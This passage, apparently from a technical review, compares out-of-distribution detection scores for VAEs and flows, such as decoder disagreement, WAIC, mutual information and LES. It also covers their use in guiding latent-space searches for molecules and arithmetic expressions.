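Sampling encoders should help most when an image is far from the training data. Training pushes every encoder towards useful codes for garments, but it doesn't make the encoders agree about a handwritten 7. Suppose five decoders all give the 7 a true log-likelihood of −240, but errors in their encoders lower the estimates by 2, 9, 4, 15 and 6 nats. The effective sample size is then 1.3 out of 5, so the detector would flag the 7 even though the decoders agree. For a garment with errors of 2, 2.3, 2.1, 1.8 and 2.2 nats, the effective sample size would be 4.8.

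### The first results

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato compared both versions with four other scores, all computed with VAEs, on 5,000 in-distribution images and 5,000 outliers. The table gives the AUROCs. Those for held-out garments are averages over five choices of the two classes left out of training.

| Score | FashionMNIST → MNIST | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Held-out garments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size, one encoder | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
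| Effective sample size, many encoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |
| Likelihood | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Typicality test | 0.482 | 0.395 | 0.482 |
| WAIC | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |

With garments as the familiar images and digits as the unfamiliar ones, a threshold that catches 80% of the digits wrongly flags 8.2% of the garments when it uses disagreement among many encoders, and 70.3% when it uses the likelihood. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, the rates are 31.0% with many encoders and 63.4% with the likelihood. The 31.0% is an improvement but still a high rate of false alarms.

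The results on held-out garments are much weaker. Even the better version wrongly flags 54% of garments of familiar kinds when it catches 80% of garments of new kinds. Some of the held-out classes closely resemble the training classes, though. One split holds out shirts and sneakers but trains the model on T-shirts, pullovers, coats and ankle boots. The posterior samples may agree about a shirt because what they learned from the other tops applies to it.

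Sampling the encoder improved detection on the two pairs of distinct datasets and slightly worsened it on the held-out garments, as the argument about unfamiliar images predicts. The differences are small, at most 0.017, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. A single encoder already gave most of the improvement over the likelihood.

The choice of benchmarks also favours disagreement. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found that likelihood did poorly when they trained on SVHN and decently when they trained on CIFAR-10, but they report only the results from training on SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Glow.

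### Two hundred decoders in both directions

Glazunov and Zarras tested every pair of datasets in both directions. This guards against a score that only measures how simple an image is, which would do well in one direction and badly in the other. They trained VAEs for 1,000 passes through the data, drew 200 decoders for each, and scored 5,120 test images from each dataset. In each of their models, all the decoders share one encoder.

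They obtained the decoders with SGHMC, SWAG, or Bayes by Backprop, a form of variational inference that learns a mean and a standard deviation for each decoder weight. The table gives the AUROCs for Bayes by Backprop.

| Score | FashionMNIST → MNIST | MNIST → FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.404 | 1.000 | 0.597 | 0.587 |
| Typicality test | 0.405 | 1.000 | 0.637 | 0.446 |
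| WAIC | 0.595 | 1.000 | 0.612 | 0.645 |
| Effective sample size | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.812 | 0.852 |
| Entropy of the weights | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.848 | 0.878 |
| Standard deviation | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.933 |

All three disagreement scores work in both directions, so they can't be measuring simplicity alone. With MNIST as the training data, even the average likelihood detects unfamiliar images almost perfectly, so disagreement is unnecessary. On the other three pairs, every disagreement score does much better than every score that depends on the level of the likelihood.

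SGHMC gave similar results, with AUROCs for the disagreement scores within 0.03 of those in the table. Its standard deviation score did best on the colour images, with an AUROC of 0.925 when the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.947 when it was trained on SVHN. In the CIFAR-10 case, the threshold that flags 80% of SVHN images also wrongly flags 12% of CIFAR-10 images.

These results also show that the choice of score matters. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato computed WAIC from five independently trained VAEs and the effective sample size from SGHMC samples, so the difference between the scores could have come from the models. Glazunov and Zarras computed both scores from the same 200 decoders. With SGHMC on garments against digits, WAIC had an AUROC of 0.558 and the effective sample size had an AUROC of 0.953.

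The better samples took much longer to produce. An ordinary VAE took 345 minutes to train, compared with 371 for SWAG, 1,473 for SGHMC and 1,628 for Bayes by Backprop. Training five separate VAEs would take about as long as Bayes by Backprop, so the extra time is mainly a disadvantage compared with training a single model. With every method, scoring an image also requires 200 likelihood estimates.

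### Why the standard deviation fails with SWAG

With SWAG, the standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.199 on garments against digits, because the decoders usually disagreed more about garments than about digits. The AUROC was much higher for the effective sample size (0.800) and the entropy (0.825).

When the training data were digits, the standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.804. So a random garment had a higher standard deviation than a random digit about 80% of the time, whether or not the model had trained on garments. On this pair of datasets, the score reflected a property of the images themselves and had almost no relation to their familiarity. Testing in only one direction could have made the score look like a good detector or a terrible one, depending on which dataset the model trained on.

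WAIC's AUROCs on these two tests were also 0.199 and 0.804. They most likely matched because the variance in WAIC was large enough to dominate the average log-likelihood. The SWAG decoders must have assigned enormously different likelihoods even to ordinary garments. Perhaps some draws from the fitted Gaussian were poor decoders that gave garments extremely low likelihoods. Such draws would raise the standard deviation but hardly affect the effective sample size. Garments also cover more of the picture than digits do, so a poor decoder can get more pixels wrong.

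On the colour pair, the standard deviation with SWAG was above chance in both directions, at 0.713 with CIFAR-10 as training data and 0.593 with SVHN. The effective sample size was again better, at 0.733 and 0.776. The standard deviation is therefore the best of these scores when the samples are good and the worst when they are bad, and a user without outliers to test on can't easily tell whether the samples are good.

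### The conflict over WAIC

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, WAIC did far better than in any of these. With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 1.00 on house numbers, compared with 0.075 for a single model's likelihood. Its AUROC was 0.997 on photographs of faces and 0.956 on small ImageNet pictures.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) also used five Glow models but could not reproduce the result on house numbers. The house numbers' WAIC scores overlapped with or exceeded those of the CIFAR-10 images, so the detector would have rated many house numbers as more ordinary than CIFAR-10 images. Changing the optimiser and stopping training early made no difference.

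Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with five models trained by flow matching, and WAIC did poorly again. The table compares the main AUROCs. For Glazunov and Zarras, who used Bayes by Backprop, the likelihood is the average over all 200 decoders.

| Source | Models | Training data → outliers | Likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 5 Glow | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.075 | 1.00 |
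| Choi and colleagues | 5 VAEs | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | 5 VAEs | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.557 | 0.541 |
| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | 5 VAEs | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| Glazunov and Zarras | 200 decoders | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.404 | 0.595 |
| Glazunov and Zarras | 200 decoders | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.597 | 0.612 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | 5 flow-matching | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 |
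| Bomatter and colleagues | 5 flow-matching | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | 5 flow-matching | CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 |

Bomatter and colleagues plotted the variance of the five log-likelihoods and found that its values for CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped heavily. This is a problem for WAIC, and the standard deviation would also have failed on these models because it ranks images exactly as the variance does.

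They suggest that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow, but stability can't be the whole explanation. If the five models had nearly agreed on every image, WAIC would have ranked the images almost as the average likelihood does, and its AUROC on house numbers should have stayed near 0.105 rather than rising to 0.332. In five of their six comparisons, WAIC moved the AUROC towards 0.5, as we would expect if the variance were large but had little to do with whether an image was familiar. With disagreement that large, the effective sample size would probably be close to one for most images, familiar or not.

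### Could the models explain it?

The difference between flows and VAEs doesn't explain the conflict, because Choi et al. and Nalisnick et al. both used Glow on the same pair of datasets. The details of training may matter more. A well-fitted Glow should map CIFAR-10 images to codes about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, but Choi et al. found that their models mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images to average distances between 42 and 54. The distances varied more from model to model for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10.

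The log-density of a code at distance r from the origin includes the term −r²/2. If one model puts an image of a house number at distance 48 and another puts it at 50, this term differs by 98 nats, though the volume term may offset some of that. A difference this large could be enough for WAIC to work. WAIC's success may therefore have depended on flows that had not fitted the data well, and the signal might disappear with better-trained models.

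Another possibility is that five models are too few. If log-likelihoods are normally distributed across models, a variance estimated from five of them has a standard error of about 71% of the true value, compared with 10% for 200 models. *Resultant* (2024) argues that WAIC should improve on the likelihood of a suitably average model if the ensemble is large enough. The argument relies on outliers having the higher variance, which is the point in dispute. WAIC also scored only about 0.6 on three of four pairs with Glazunov and Zarras' 200 decoders, which is evidence against the argument. But those decoders came from one training run per method, so 200 independent models might behave differently.

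The direction of the test doesn't by itself explain the conflicting results either. Choi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato trained on SVHN, but WAIC also failed for Nalisnick and colleagues and for Bomatter and colleagues when they tested in the same direction as Choi and colleagues.

How researchers obtain the posterior samples could matter more than any of these. With five independent VAEs trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found that WAIC had an AUROC of 0.293, well below the likelihood's 0.574. This suggests that the models often disagreed more about the house numbers they were trained on than about CIFAR-10 images. Glazunov and Zarras found the opposite on the same pair with SGHMC decoders, where the standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.947. Independent training runs may end up with different likelihoods even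 for familiar images, while decoders sampled during one run may agree more closely about them. If so, the advantage of ensembles among classifiers would not carry over to generative models. Neither paper tests this by computing the standard deviation from both kinds of samples.

### The decoder's likelihood

For the greyscale pair, part of the answer lies in how the VAEs measure pixel errors. Choi and colleagues' VAEs and Glazunov and Zarras' VAEs use a Bernoulli likelihood, which treats each pixel as the result of a coin toss. If a pixel has brightness v, between 0 and 1, and the decoder predicts p, the pixel's log-likelihood is

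v log p + (1 − v) log (1 − p)

This is correct for pixels that are either black or white. For grey pixels, it adds a cost that has nothing to do with the model. The expression is highest when p = v, where it equals −h(v), with

h(v) = −v log v − (1 − v) log (1 − v)

A pixel of brightness 0.5 lowers an image's log-likelihood by 0.693 nats even when it is reconstructed perfectly, while a perfectly reconstructed black or white pixel doesn't lower it at all. A garment with 400 pixels of brightness 0.5 therefore loses at least 277 nats, however good the decoder is. Handwritten digits lose very little this way because they are almost entirely black and white, so a VAE trained on garments can assign them a high likelihood without reconstructing them well.

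Choi and colleagues found that their first VAE trained on FashionMNIST reconstructed garments properly but turned digits into barely recognisable shapes, even though the numerical reconstruction errors for the two datasets were similar. They therefore retrained the models with a tenth of the usual weight on the KL penalty in the evidence lower bound, which makes a VAE reconstruct its training images more faithfully. Since they made this change after seeing poor results on outliers, their AUROC of 0.766 for WAIC on this pair of datasets is probably optimistic. The KL term alone did better, at 0.871, and it doesn't include the penalty for grey pixels.

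The unavoidable cost cancels out of the disagreement scores. For any decoder, a pixel's log-likelihood is −h(v) minus the KL divergence between a coin with probability v and a coin with probability p. Only the divergence depends on the decoder. Averaging over latent codes doesn't change this, so for every posterior sample

log p(x|θ_m) = −Σ h(v) + r_m(x)

where the sum runs over the pixels and r_m(x) measures how well sample m can account for the image. The first term is the same for every sample, so it cancels just as a change of coordinates does, but it remains in WAIC. This helps to explain why, with the same 200 decoders, disagreement separates garments from digits while WAIC hardly does.

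On colour images, a Bernoulli decoder may make the plain likelihood a better detector. Because h(v) is highest at medium brightness, low-contrast images are penalised most. SVHN images have less contrast than CIFAR-10 images, so a Bernoulli decoder should lower their likelihoods, whereas Glow tends to give them higher ones. This may be why the average likelihood had an AUROC of 0.597 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in Glazunov and Zarras' experiments, but only 0.075 in Choi and colleagues' experiments with Glow. Neither paper tested this directly by changing only the decoder's likelihood.

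### Altered images and other kinds of data

Some of Choi and colleagues' tests used altered versions of the training images. On images altered specifically to raise a VAE's likelihood, a single model's likelihood had an AUROC of almost zero and WAIC had an AUROC of 1.00, presumably because an alteration that raises one model's likelihood has less effect on the others.

WAIC did much worse on images turned upside down. With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, it separated house numbers perfectly, but its AUROC on inverted photographs was 0.504, about the same as chance. ODIN, a detector based on a classifier's confidence, scored 0.842. The Glow models may depend almost entirely on relationships between neighbouring pixels, which inversion barely changes. WAIC did better with VAEs on upside-down garments, but still scored only 0.740.

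Choi and colleagues also tested disagreement among generative adversarial networks, which have no usable likelihood. Each network has a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. The discriminators learn somewhat different boundaries around the training data, so the variance of their outputs can serve as an outlier score. With MNIST as training data and Omniglot characters as outliers, the variance achieved an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.527 for a single discriminator. WAIC from the VAEs achieved 0.985 on the same pair.

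Disagreement barely helped on a dataset of credit card transactions. Choi and colleagues trained VAEs on normal transactions only and tested them on 492 normal and 492 fraudulent ones. A single model had an AUROC of 0.946, and WAIC from five models had 0.947. A classifier trained on examples of fraud scored 0.991. Likelihood already works well on many tabular datasets of this kind, so disagreement has little to correct.

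The images scored in these experiments were all 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, so the results don't show how well disagreement among generative models would work on larger images such as medical scans. The thyroid ultrasound study by Sadib and colleagues used larger images, but it measured disagreement among classifiers. Computing time would be one obstacle. Bomatter and colleagues needed about 20 hours to train each flow-matching model and about six minutes to compute one model's likelihood for 1,000 small images, so five models would take about half an hour per 1,000 images.

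Larger images also make it easier to build a misleading benchmark. Bomatter and colleagues point to an experiment by Alvin Heng and colleagues, who used a single diffusion model to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA. The AUROC was 0.999 when they enlarged the lower-resolution images to match the others, but 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution images instead. The detector was apparently responding to the blur that enlargement adds. A test of disagreement on images from different cameras or scanners would have to rule out the same shortcut.

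## How can one tell whether a point in latent space is out of distribution?

Someone searching a VAE's latent space needs to know whether the decoder is reliable at a code that was not obtained by encoding an image, molecule or other object. The detector therefore has to start from the code, whereas a detector for images starts from an image.

In drug design, the usual example, a VAE gives each molecule a code that can vary continuously even though the molecule itself can't. In Bayesian optimisation, a program fits a model that predicts the desired property from the code, picks the code expected to improve the property most, decodes it, measures the result and repeats. A simpler method starts from a known molecule's code and follows the gradient of a network that predicts the property.

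Neither method keeps the search near the codes of real molecules. The predictions may be highest in regions with no data to correct them, and the decoder wasn't trained there either. Many decoders write a molecule as a SMILES string, in which letters stand for atoms and a pair of matching digits marks where a ring closes. For example, C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbon atoms, but C1CCCCC2 is invalid because its digits don't match. A search that drifts too far from the codes of real molecules produces mostly invalid strings.

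### Averaging over what the decoder might produce

The scores for images need an x, and here there is only a code z. Each posterior sample θ_m turns z into a distribution over objects, p(x|z,θ_m), so a score for z has to average over the objects that might result. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato call their version the expected disagreement:

D(z) = E[ESS(x)] ≈ (1/N) Σ ESS(xₙ)

We can score a latent point z by decoding it repeatedly into objects x₁ to x_N, computing the effective sample size (ESS) of the likelihood weights for each object, and averaging the results. A low score suggests that z is out-of-distribution (OoD). For example, if there are five decoders and two decoded images have effective sample sizes of 4.6 and 1.4, the score is 3.0.

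The effective sample size in this formula uses p(x|θ_m), the probability of the image averaged over all possible codes. The score therefore treats each decoded image like any other input, and z affects it only through the images it yields. Suppose one decoder turns z into an ordinary boot and another turns it into an ordinary dress. All the decoders may still agree on how likely each image is, in which case the score would be high even though they disagree about what z represents.

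The decoders must also share a latent space. Two VAEs trained separately can use the same coordinates for different features, so their decoders would disagree about every code, even familiar ones. This rules out an ensemble of independently trained models, which is the strongest method for classifiers. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato use the version of their model where all decoders share one encoder.

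### Mutual information at a latent point

*Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal, 2021) treats the decoder much like a classifier whose input is z and whose "label" is a whole object. The mutual information between the object and the decoder's parameters therefore has the same form as for a classifier, with p(x|z,θ) in place of the label probabilities.

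The difficulty is the number of possible labels. Their molecule decoder writes strings of 120 symbols from a set of 35, including the padding symbol, which allows about 10¹⁸⁵ strings. Summing over all of them is impossible, and strings drawn uniformly at random are nearly all gibberish that contributes almost nothing to the sum. Notin and colleagues therefore let the decoders propose the strings:

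1. Draw one decoder from the posterior and use it to generate an object x from z.
2. Draw M more decoders and compute the probability p_m = p(x|z,θ_m) that each gives to x. For a decoder that writes one character at a time, this is the product of the characters' probabilities.
3. Compute the average probability p̄ and the object's contribution to the mutual information, h(x) = (1/M) Σ p_m log p_m − p̄ log p̄.
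4. Divide h(x) by p̄, to correct for the fact that probable objects come up more often.
5. Repeat for N objects and average the results.

The main experiments use 100 objects and 100 decoders, or 10,000 probabilities for each code. On the molecule decoder, the estimates varied 2 to 10 times less between runs, relative to their mean, than estimates from uniformly drawn strings.

### Derivation: each term is an information gain

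A short derivation from this formula connects it to the scores for images. Let w_m = p_m / Σ pₙ be the normalised likelihood weights, now computed from p(x|z,θ_m). Since Σ pₙ = M p̄, each ratio p_m/p̄ equals M w_m, and

h(x)/p̄ = Σ w_m log p_m − log p̄ = Σ w_m log (M w_m) = log M − H[w]

So each term in the average is the information gain from observing x, which equals log M minus the entropy of the weights. The mutual information at z is the expected information gain, or how far the posterior would move on average if we learned what z should decode to.

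For example, suppose that four decoders give a decoded string probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These sum to 1, so they are also the weights. Their entropy is 1.28 nats and log 4 is 1.39, so the gain is 0.11. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the weights are 0.971 for the first decoder and 0.0097 for each of the others, and the gain is 1.22. The decoders nearly agree about the first string, while observing the second would strongly favor one decoder.

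Every term in the identity lies between zero and log M, so no single string can dominate the average. With 100 decoders, the score therefore can't exceed 4.61 nats. The decoders' log probabilities for a long string can easily differ by more than that, so codes far from the data may all score close to the maximum. That doesn't matter for a filter that only has to reject them, but the score may not show which of two bad codes is worse.

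As with images, the overall level of the probabilities cancels, so the test does not flag a code as out of distribution if all the decoders would produce the same nonsense from it.

Unlike testing an image, testing z doesn't require estimating an integral over codes, because the decoder gives p(x|z,θ) directly. For the same reason, the encoder's errors can't affect the score.

### The 2019 experiment

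Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato had no dataset of labelled codes to test on, so they made one. They trained their model on FashionMNIST and drew 10,000 codes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 10,000 in every direction. They decoded each code into 32 images and computed the average mutual information of five classifiers on those images. They labelled the 5,000 codes with the lowest values as in-distribution and the other 5,000 as OoD.

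They compared expected disagreement with two baselines:

- The prior-shell score is the distance from z to the sphere of radius √(d − 1), where d is the number of latent dimensions. Most of the probability of a standard Gaussian prior lies near this sphere.
- The aggregated-posterior score is the log-density of z under the average of the encoder's Gaussians for all the training images. To save time, they used only the 100 training codes nearest to z.

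The prior-shell score applies the idea behind the typicality test to codes and has the same weakness, which is that an unusual code can still score as typical. For example, a code with one coordinate equal to √(d − 1) and zeros elsewhere lies exactly on the sphere, although in 50 dimensions that coordinate is seven standard deviations from the mean. The aggregated posterior can identify such a code, as well as gaps between clusters of training codes, but it depends on the encoder and requires storing the training codes.

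Expected disagreement was clearly better than either baseline at separating the two groups. But this is weak evidence that it detects unfamiliar codes, because the labels come from another disagreement score, computed from five classifiers. If z decodes to a shapeless blob that all five confidently classify as a bag, the blob is labeled in-distribution. If the decoders also agree about the blob, missing it counts as a correct answer. The test isn't circular, since the classifiers were trained separately from the VAE, but it only shows that decoders tend to disagree where classifiers do. That could happen even if both miss the same unfamiliar codes.

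The choice of codes is another problem. A variance of 10,000 means a standard deviation of 100 in each coordinate, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1. Even in a two-dimensional latent space, only about six of the 10,000 codes would have both coordinates between −3 and 3, and in ten dimensions there would almost certainly be none. Nearly all the codes labelled in-distribution were therefore far from the region the prior covers. The baselines would have called almost everything OoD, arguably correctly, but their scores were lowered for not ranking these codes in the same order as the classifiers did.

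### Decoder uncertainty on digits and expressions

Notin and colleagues labeled points by whether the decoded object is valid. This label is more independent because a program can check whether a string follows the rules of SMILES without using the VAE. Validity still isn't the same as being in distribution, since a decoder can produce an invalid string from a code close to the training data.

They drew posterior samples with dropout and first compared four groups of codes: encoded training objects, encoded test objects, draws from the prior, and draws from a much wider Gaussian. For molecules, where the wider Gaussian had a standard deviation of 10, the mutual information values of the first three groups overlapped strongly, and those of the fourth group did not overlap with them at all. The groups were also fairly well separated for digits and arithmetic expressions. However, codes this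 remote are easy cases, and a search passes through many less extreme ones.

The search experiments test such codes. The program rejects a step if the mutual information at the new code is above a threshold, which the researchers set from the values at training codes. One illustration used handwritten 3s, with the goal of making the digit as thick as possible. The search ended in white blobs without the threshold, but the best results with it were thick, still recognisable 3s.

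The next task was to find a formula close to ⅓·x·sin(x²), using a VAE trained on 80,000 expressions of at most 19 characters. With Bayesian optimisation, 77% of the decoded expressions were valid without a threshold and 98% with one. The threshold also raised the average score of the ten best expressions from −0.96 to −0.70, where zero is a perfect fit. Rejecting codes with a low density under the prior did not improve validity, which was 76%.

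### Molecules and the token-independence shortcut

The harder test used a VAE with 56 latent dimensions, trained on 250,000 drug-like molecules. The goal was to find molecules with a high penalised logP. This score measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol than in water, with deductions for being hard to synthesise and for containing large rings. Each run proposed 100 molecules, and the table gives averages over ten runs. The search bounds set how far the search could go in latent space.

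| Codes rejected by | Valid (bounds 5) | Valid (10) | Valid (15) | Top-ten score (5) | Top-ten score (10) | Top-ten score (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 1% | 1% | 2.5 | −2.3 | 5.0 |
| Low prior density | 30% | 3% | 1% | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Token-independence estimate | 21% | 2% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Mutual information | 33% | 11% | 5% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 9.9 |

Mutual information gave the most valid molecules and the highest scores at every setting. Its validity was 1.5 times that of the unconstrained search at first and about ten times when the bounds were 10, though 89% of its proposals were still invalid there. With 100 proposals per run, a validity of 1% means about one valid molecule, so several of the scores for the wider bounds are based on very few molecules.

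The threshold for these results was the 99th percentile of the values at training codes. With bounds of 5, making the filter stricter by lowering the threshold to the median raised validity from 33% to 55% and the top-ten score from 3.0 to 3.4. This suggests that the search had been wasting proposals on codes that were only moderately uncertain.

The token-independence estimate approximates the mutual information with less computation. It generates a string, measures the decoders' disagreement about each character given the characters before it, and adds up the results, ignoring dependencies between characters. It worked about as well as the full estimate on the short arithmetic expressions, with 96% validity. On molecules of up to 120 characters, it was no better than having no filter, because it gave most of the remote codes very low uncertainty. Notin and colleagues attribute the failure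 to ignoring these dependencies. A character in a SMILES string often makes sense only together with one much earlier, such as the digit that opened a ring.

Filtering by prior density kept more results valid when the search followed a gradient from known molecules (56.6%, compared with 21.5% for mutual information and 4.1% with no filter). Filtering by mutual information still led to better molecules, with a top-ten score of 4.9 against 4.3. So a filter that keeps the search close to the prior can be safer, but the search may miss better molecules.

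A high score doesn't guarantee a useful molecule. Notin and colleagues also tested a junction tree VAE, which assembles molecules from chemical fragments so that every result is valid. Without a filter, its best molecule scored 23.7, but only 1% of the top-ten molecules passed a set of rules that exclude unstable, reactive or impractical compounds. Rejecting codes with high mutual information raised this share to 89%. With this filter, the best molecule that passed the rules scored 7.7 on average, compared with 3.0 with the prior-density filter and 1.2 with no filter. The table counts any valid molecule, so some of its high scores may also belong to compounds that would fail these rules.

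### A score without a posterior

Estimating mutual information takes many passes through the decoder, and Notin and colleagues use the estimate only to accept or reject codes. *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES* (Ronen, Humayun and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Latent Exploration Score (LES), which needs just one trained decoder and has a gradient that the search can follow.

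LES measures how much the decoder stretches the space around z. Consider the decoder as a function G that turns z into a table of probabilities, one for each possible character at each position, together with the constants that normalise them. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the latent coordinates. Then

LES(z) = −½ log det(JᵀJ)

If a small step in one latent direction changes the output by 0.1 times the step's length, and a step in the other direction changes it by 0.5 times, an area shrinks to 0.05 times its size and LES is 3.0. If the factors are 2 and 5, the area grows tenfold and LES is −2.3. A high LES suggests that the latent point is in distribution.

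The formula comes from the change-of-variables rule for densities. If codes follow the prior, the log-density of the decoder's output is log p(z) + LES(z). Ronen and colleagues drop the prior term because it was negligible for the decoders they studied. They argue that training makes a good decoder concentrate its outputs near the training data, so the density should be higher there. This is a hypothesis, and they advise against using LES with a decoder that fits its data badly.

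Because LES is a log-density, it depends on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the latent space unevenly and adjusting the decoder to match would change how LES ranks the codes, even though each code would still decode to the same objects. The mutual information would stay the same because it depends only on the probabilities of those objects.

LES also requires that different codes give different outputs. If a whole region of latent space decoded to the same table of probabilities, the derivatives would be zero and LES would be infinite, so every point in the region would be scored as in distribution. Ronen and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and report that they never encountered a zero gradient. A milder version of the problem could occur when the decoder gives one character at each position a probability near 1, because a small change in z then hardly changes the output and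 the gradients are close to zero.

### LES against decoder uncertainty

Ronen and colleagues compared the scores on 22 VAEs. For each VAE, they drew 500 codes from the training data, 500 from the prior and 500 from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, and tested how well each score predicted whether a code would decode to something valid. Every SELFIES string represents a molecule, so for SELFIES "valid" means that the molecule passes a set of quality filters. The table gives average AUROCs. An AUROC here is the probability that a score ranks a valid code above an invalid one.

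| VAEs | LES | Decoder uncertainty | Likelihood | Distance to training codes | Prior density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES (9) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Expressions (9) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| SELFIES (3) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| SELFIES, pretrained (1) | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All 22 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

Decoder uncertainty is the mutual information measure from Notin and colleagues. LES scored higher than decoder uncertainty on 16 of the VAEs, the same on five and lower on one. Much of the difference in their averages comes from the pretrained SELFIES VAE, on which decoder uncertainty did worse than chance. Without that model, the averages are 0.94 for LES and 0.90 for decoder uncertainty.

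The comparison used ten sampled decoders and 40 decoded objects per code. Notin and colleagues used 100 of each, which requires 25 times as many probabilities. A larger sample might have narrowed the accuracy gap between decoder uncertainty and LES, but it would have made decoder uncertainty even slower. Ronen and colleagues timed both methods on ten of the models, scoring 20 codes on one graphics processor. LES took 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 for decoder uncertainty, and was faster on nine of the ten models. On the largest model, with 256 latent dimensions, LES took 7.4 seconds and decoder uncertainty took 42.9. The time for part of the LES computation grows with the cube of the number of latent dimensions, so LES could become slow for much larger models.

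The likelihood column may be the strongest challenge to both methods. This score is the probability that a single decoder gives to the most likely object from z. It took 0.11 seconds and had a higher average AUROC than disagreement among ten decoders, partly because the label is whether the decoded string is invalid. A decoder with high uncertainty about each character will often produce strings that break the rules, whether that uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Mutual information removes the aleatoric part, but that part helps to predict invalid strings even if it is a poor guide to whether the code is unfamiliar. Similarly, total uncertainty predicts a classifier's mistakes better than disagreement does.

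Prior density gave strange results. An AUROC of 0.04 means that valid codes nearly always had a lower prior density than invalid ones. Ronen and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the encoders placed real molecules unusually far from the origin, or the calculation reversed the sign of the score. If the sign was wrong, the average AUROC would be 0.71 instead of 0.29, which would make prior density a respectable baseline for molecules.

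Ronen and colleagues also used the scores to guide 30 searches. On average, 62% of the solutions were valid with LES, 64% with a threshold on decoder uncertainty and 55% with neither. The solutions were better with LES, whose 20 best had an average within one standard deviation of the best method's in 22 searches, compared with three for the threshold and seven for the unguided search. This conflicts with Notin and colleagues' finding that the threshold improved both validity and scores. Ronen and colleagues stopped each ascent when the uncertainty exceeded the threshold, which may have ended many searches too early. Their unguided search also took only ten small steps at a time, so it had less chance to drift.

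### Should the search use latent space at all?

Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, argue that the usual search method causes much of the trouble. One of their objections is that a molecule's properties are hard to predict from its code. The VAE learned its codes without knowing the property, so similar molecules may have distant codes. The decoder is also random, so one code can yield several molecules with different properties.

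They also object that programs usually confine the search to a box around the origin, on the assumption that the decoder works best there. A box doesn't match the thin shell, at a radius of about √d, that holds most of the prior's probability. In 128 dimensions the shell's radius is about 11.3. If each coordinate can range from −5 to 5, a random point in the box is about 32.7 from the origin, almost three times as far out. Points near the centre of the box are also unlike training codes, because they are closer to the origin than the shell is.

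Moss and colleagues report that 95% of 5,000 training molecules had codes within a shell only 0.06 thick, which supports their case against boxes. But this shell is also much thinner than the prior's. The middle 95% of prior draws span about 2.8 in distance from the origin. If both figures use the same units, no more than about 3% of prior draws could land in the training codes' shell. A code can therefore be typical of the prior and still be unlike the training codes.

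Their alternative is COWBOYS, short for Categorical Optimisation With Belief Of underlYing Structure. It predicts properties from the molecules' chemical features instead of their codes and uses the VAE only to generate candidates. In principle, it draws molecules from the VAE and keeps those that the predictor expects to beat the best one so far. Since this would reject almost everything, the program uses a Markov chain that moves through latent space while respecting the prior. In the standard form of this chain, each proposal is

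z′ = √(1 − b²) z + b ξ

where ξ is a fresh draw from the prior and b sets the size of the step. If z has an average squared length of d, so does z′, and the chain stays near the shell without any test for OoD codes.

On a benchmark of 25 objectives with 300 evaluations each, COWBOYS had the highest average score on 19. The competing methods included genetic algorithms and several kinds of Bayesian optimisation, but none that filtered codes by decoder uncertainty or LES. The experiments therefore support COWBOYS's way of searching, but they don't show whether it makes a detector unnecessary. Moss and colleagues also limit their claims to small budgets, because their property predictor can't yet handle tens of thousands of evaluations.

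The two approaches make different assumptions about whether the best objects lie near the prior. Notin and colleagues consider decoder uncertainty most valuable when the search has to go far from the prior. One result in the COWBOYS benchmark fits that view. On logP without penalties, COWBOYS averaged 10.7, while a search along random lines in latent space averaged 19.5. But on this kind of objective, the junction tree VAE reached its highest scores with molecules that failed the quality rules, and the benchmark score alone doesn't show whether the molecules behind the 19.5 would pass them.

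## Is it better to score an input by its pixels or by its learned representation?

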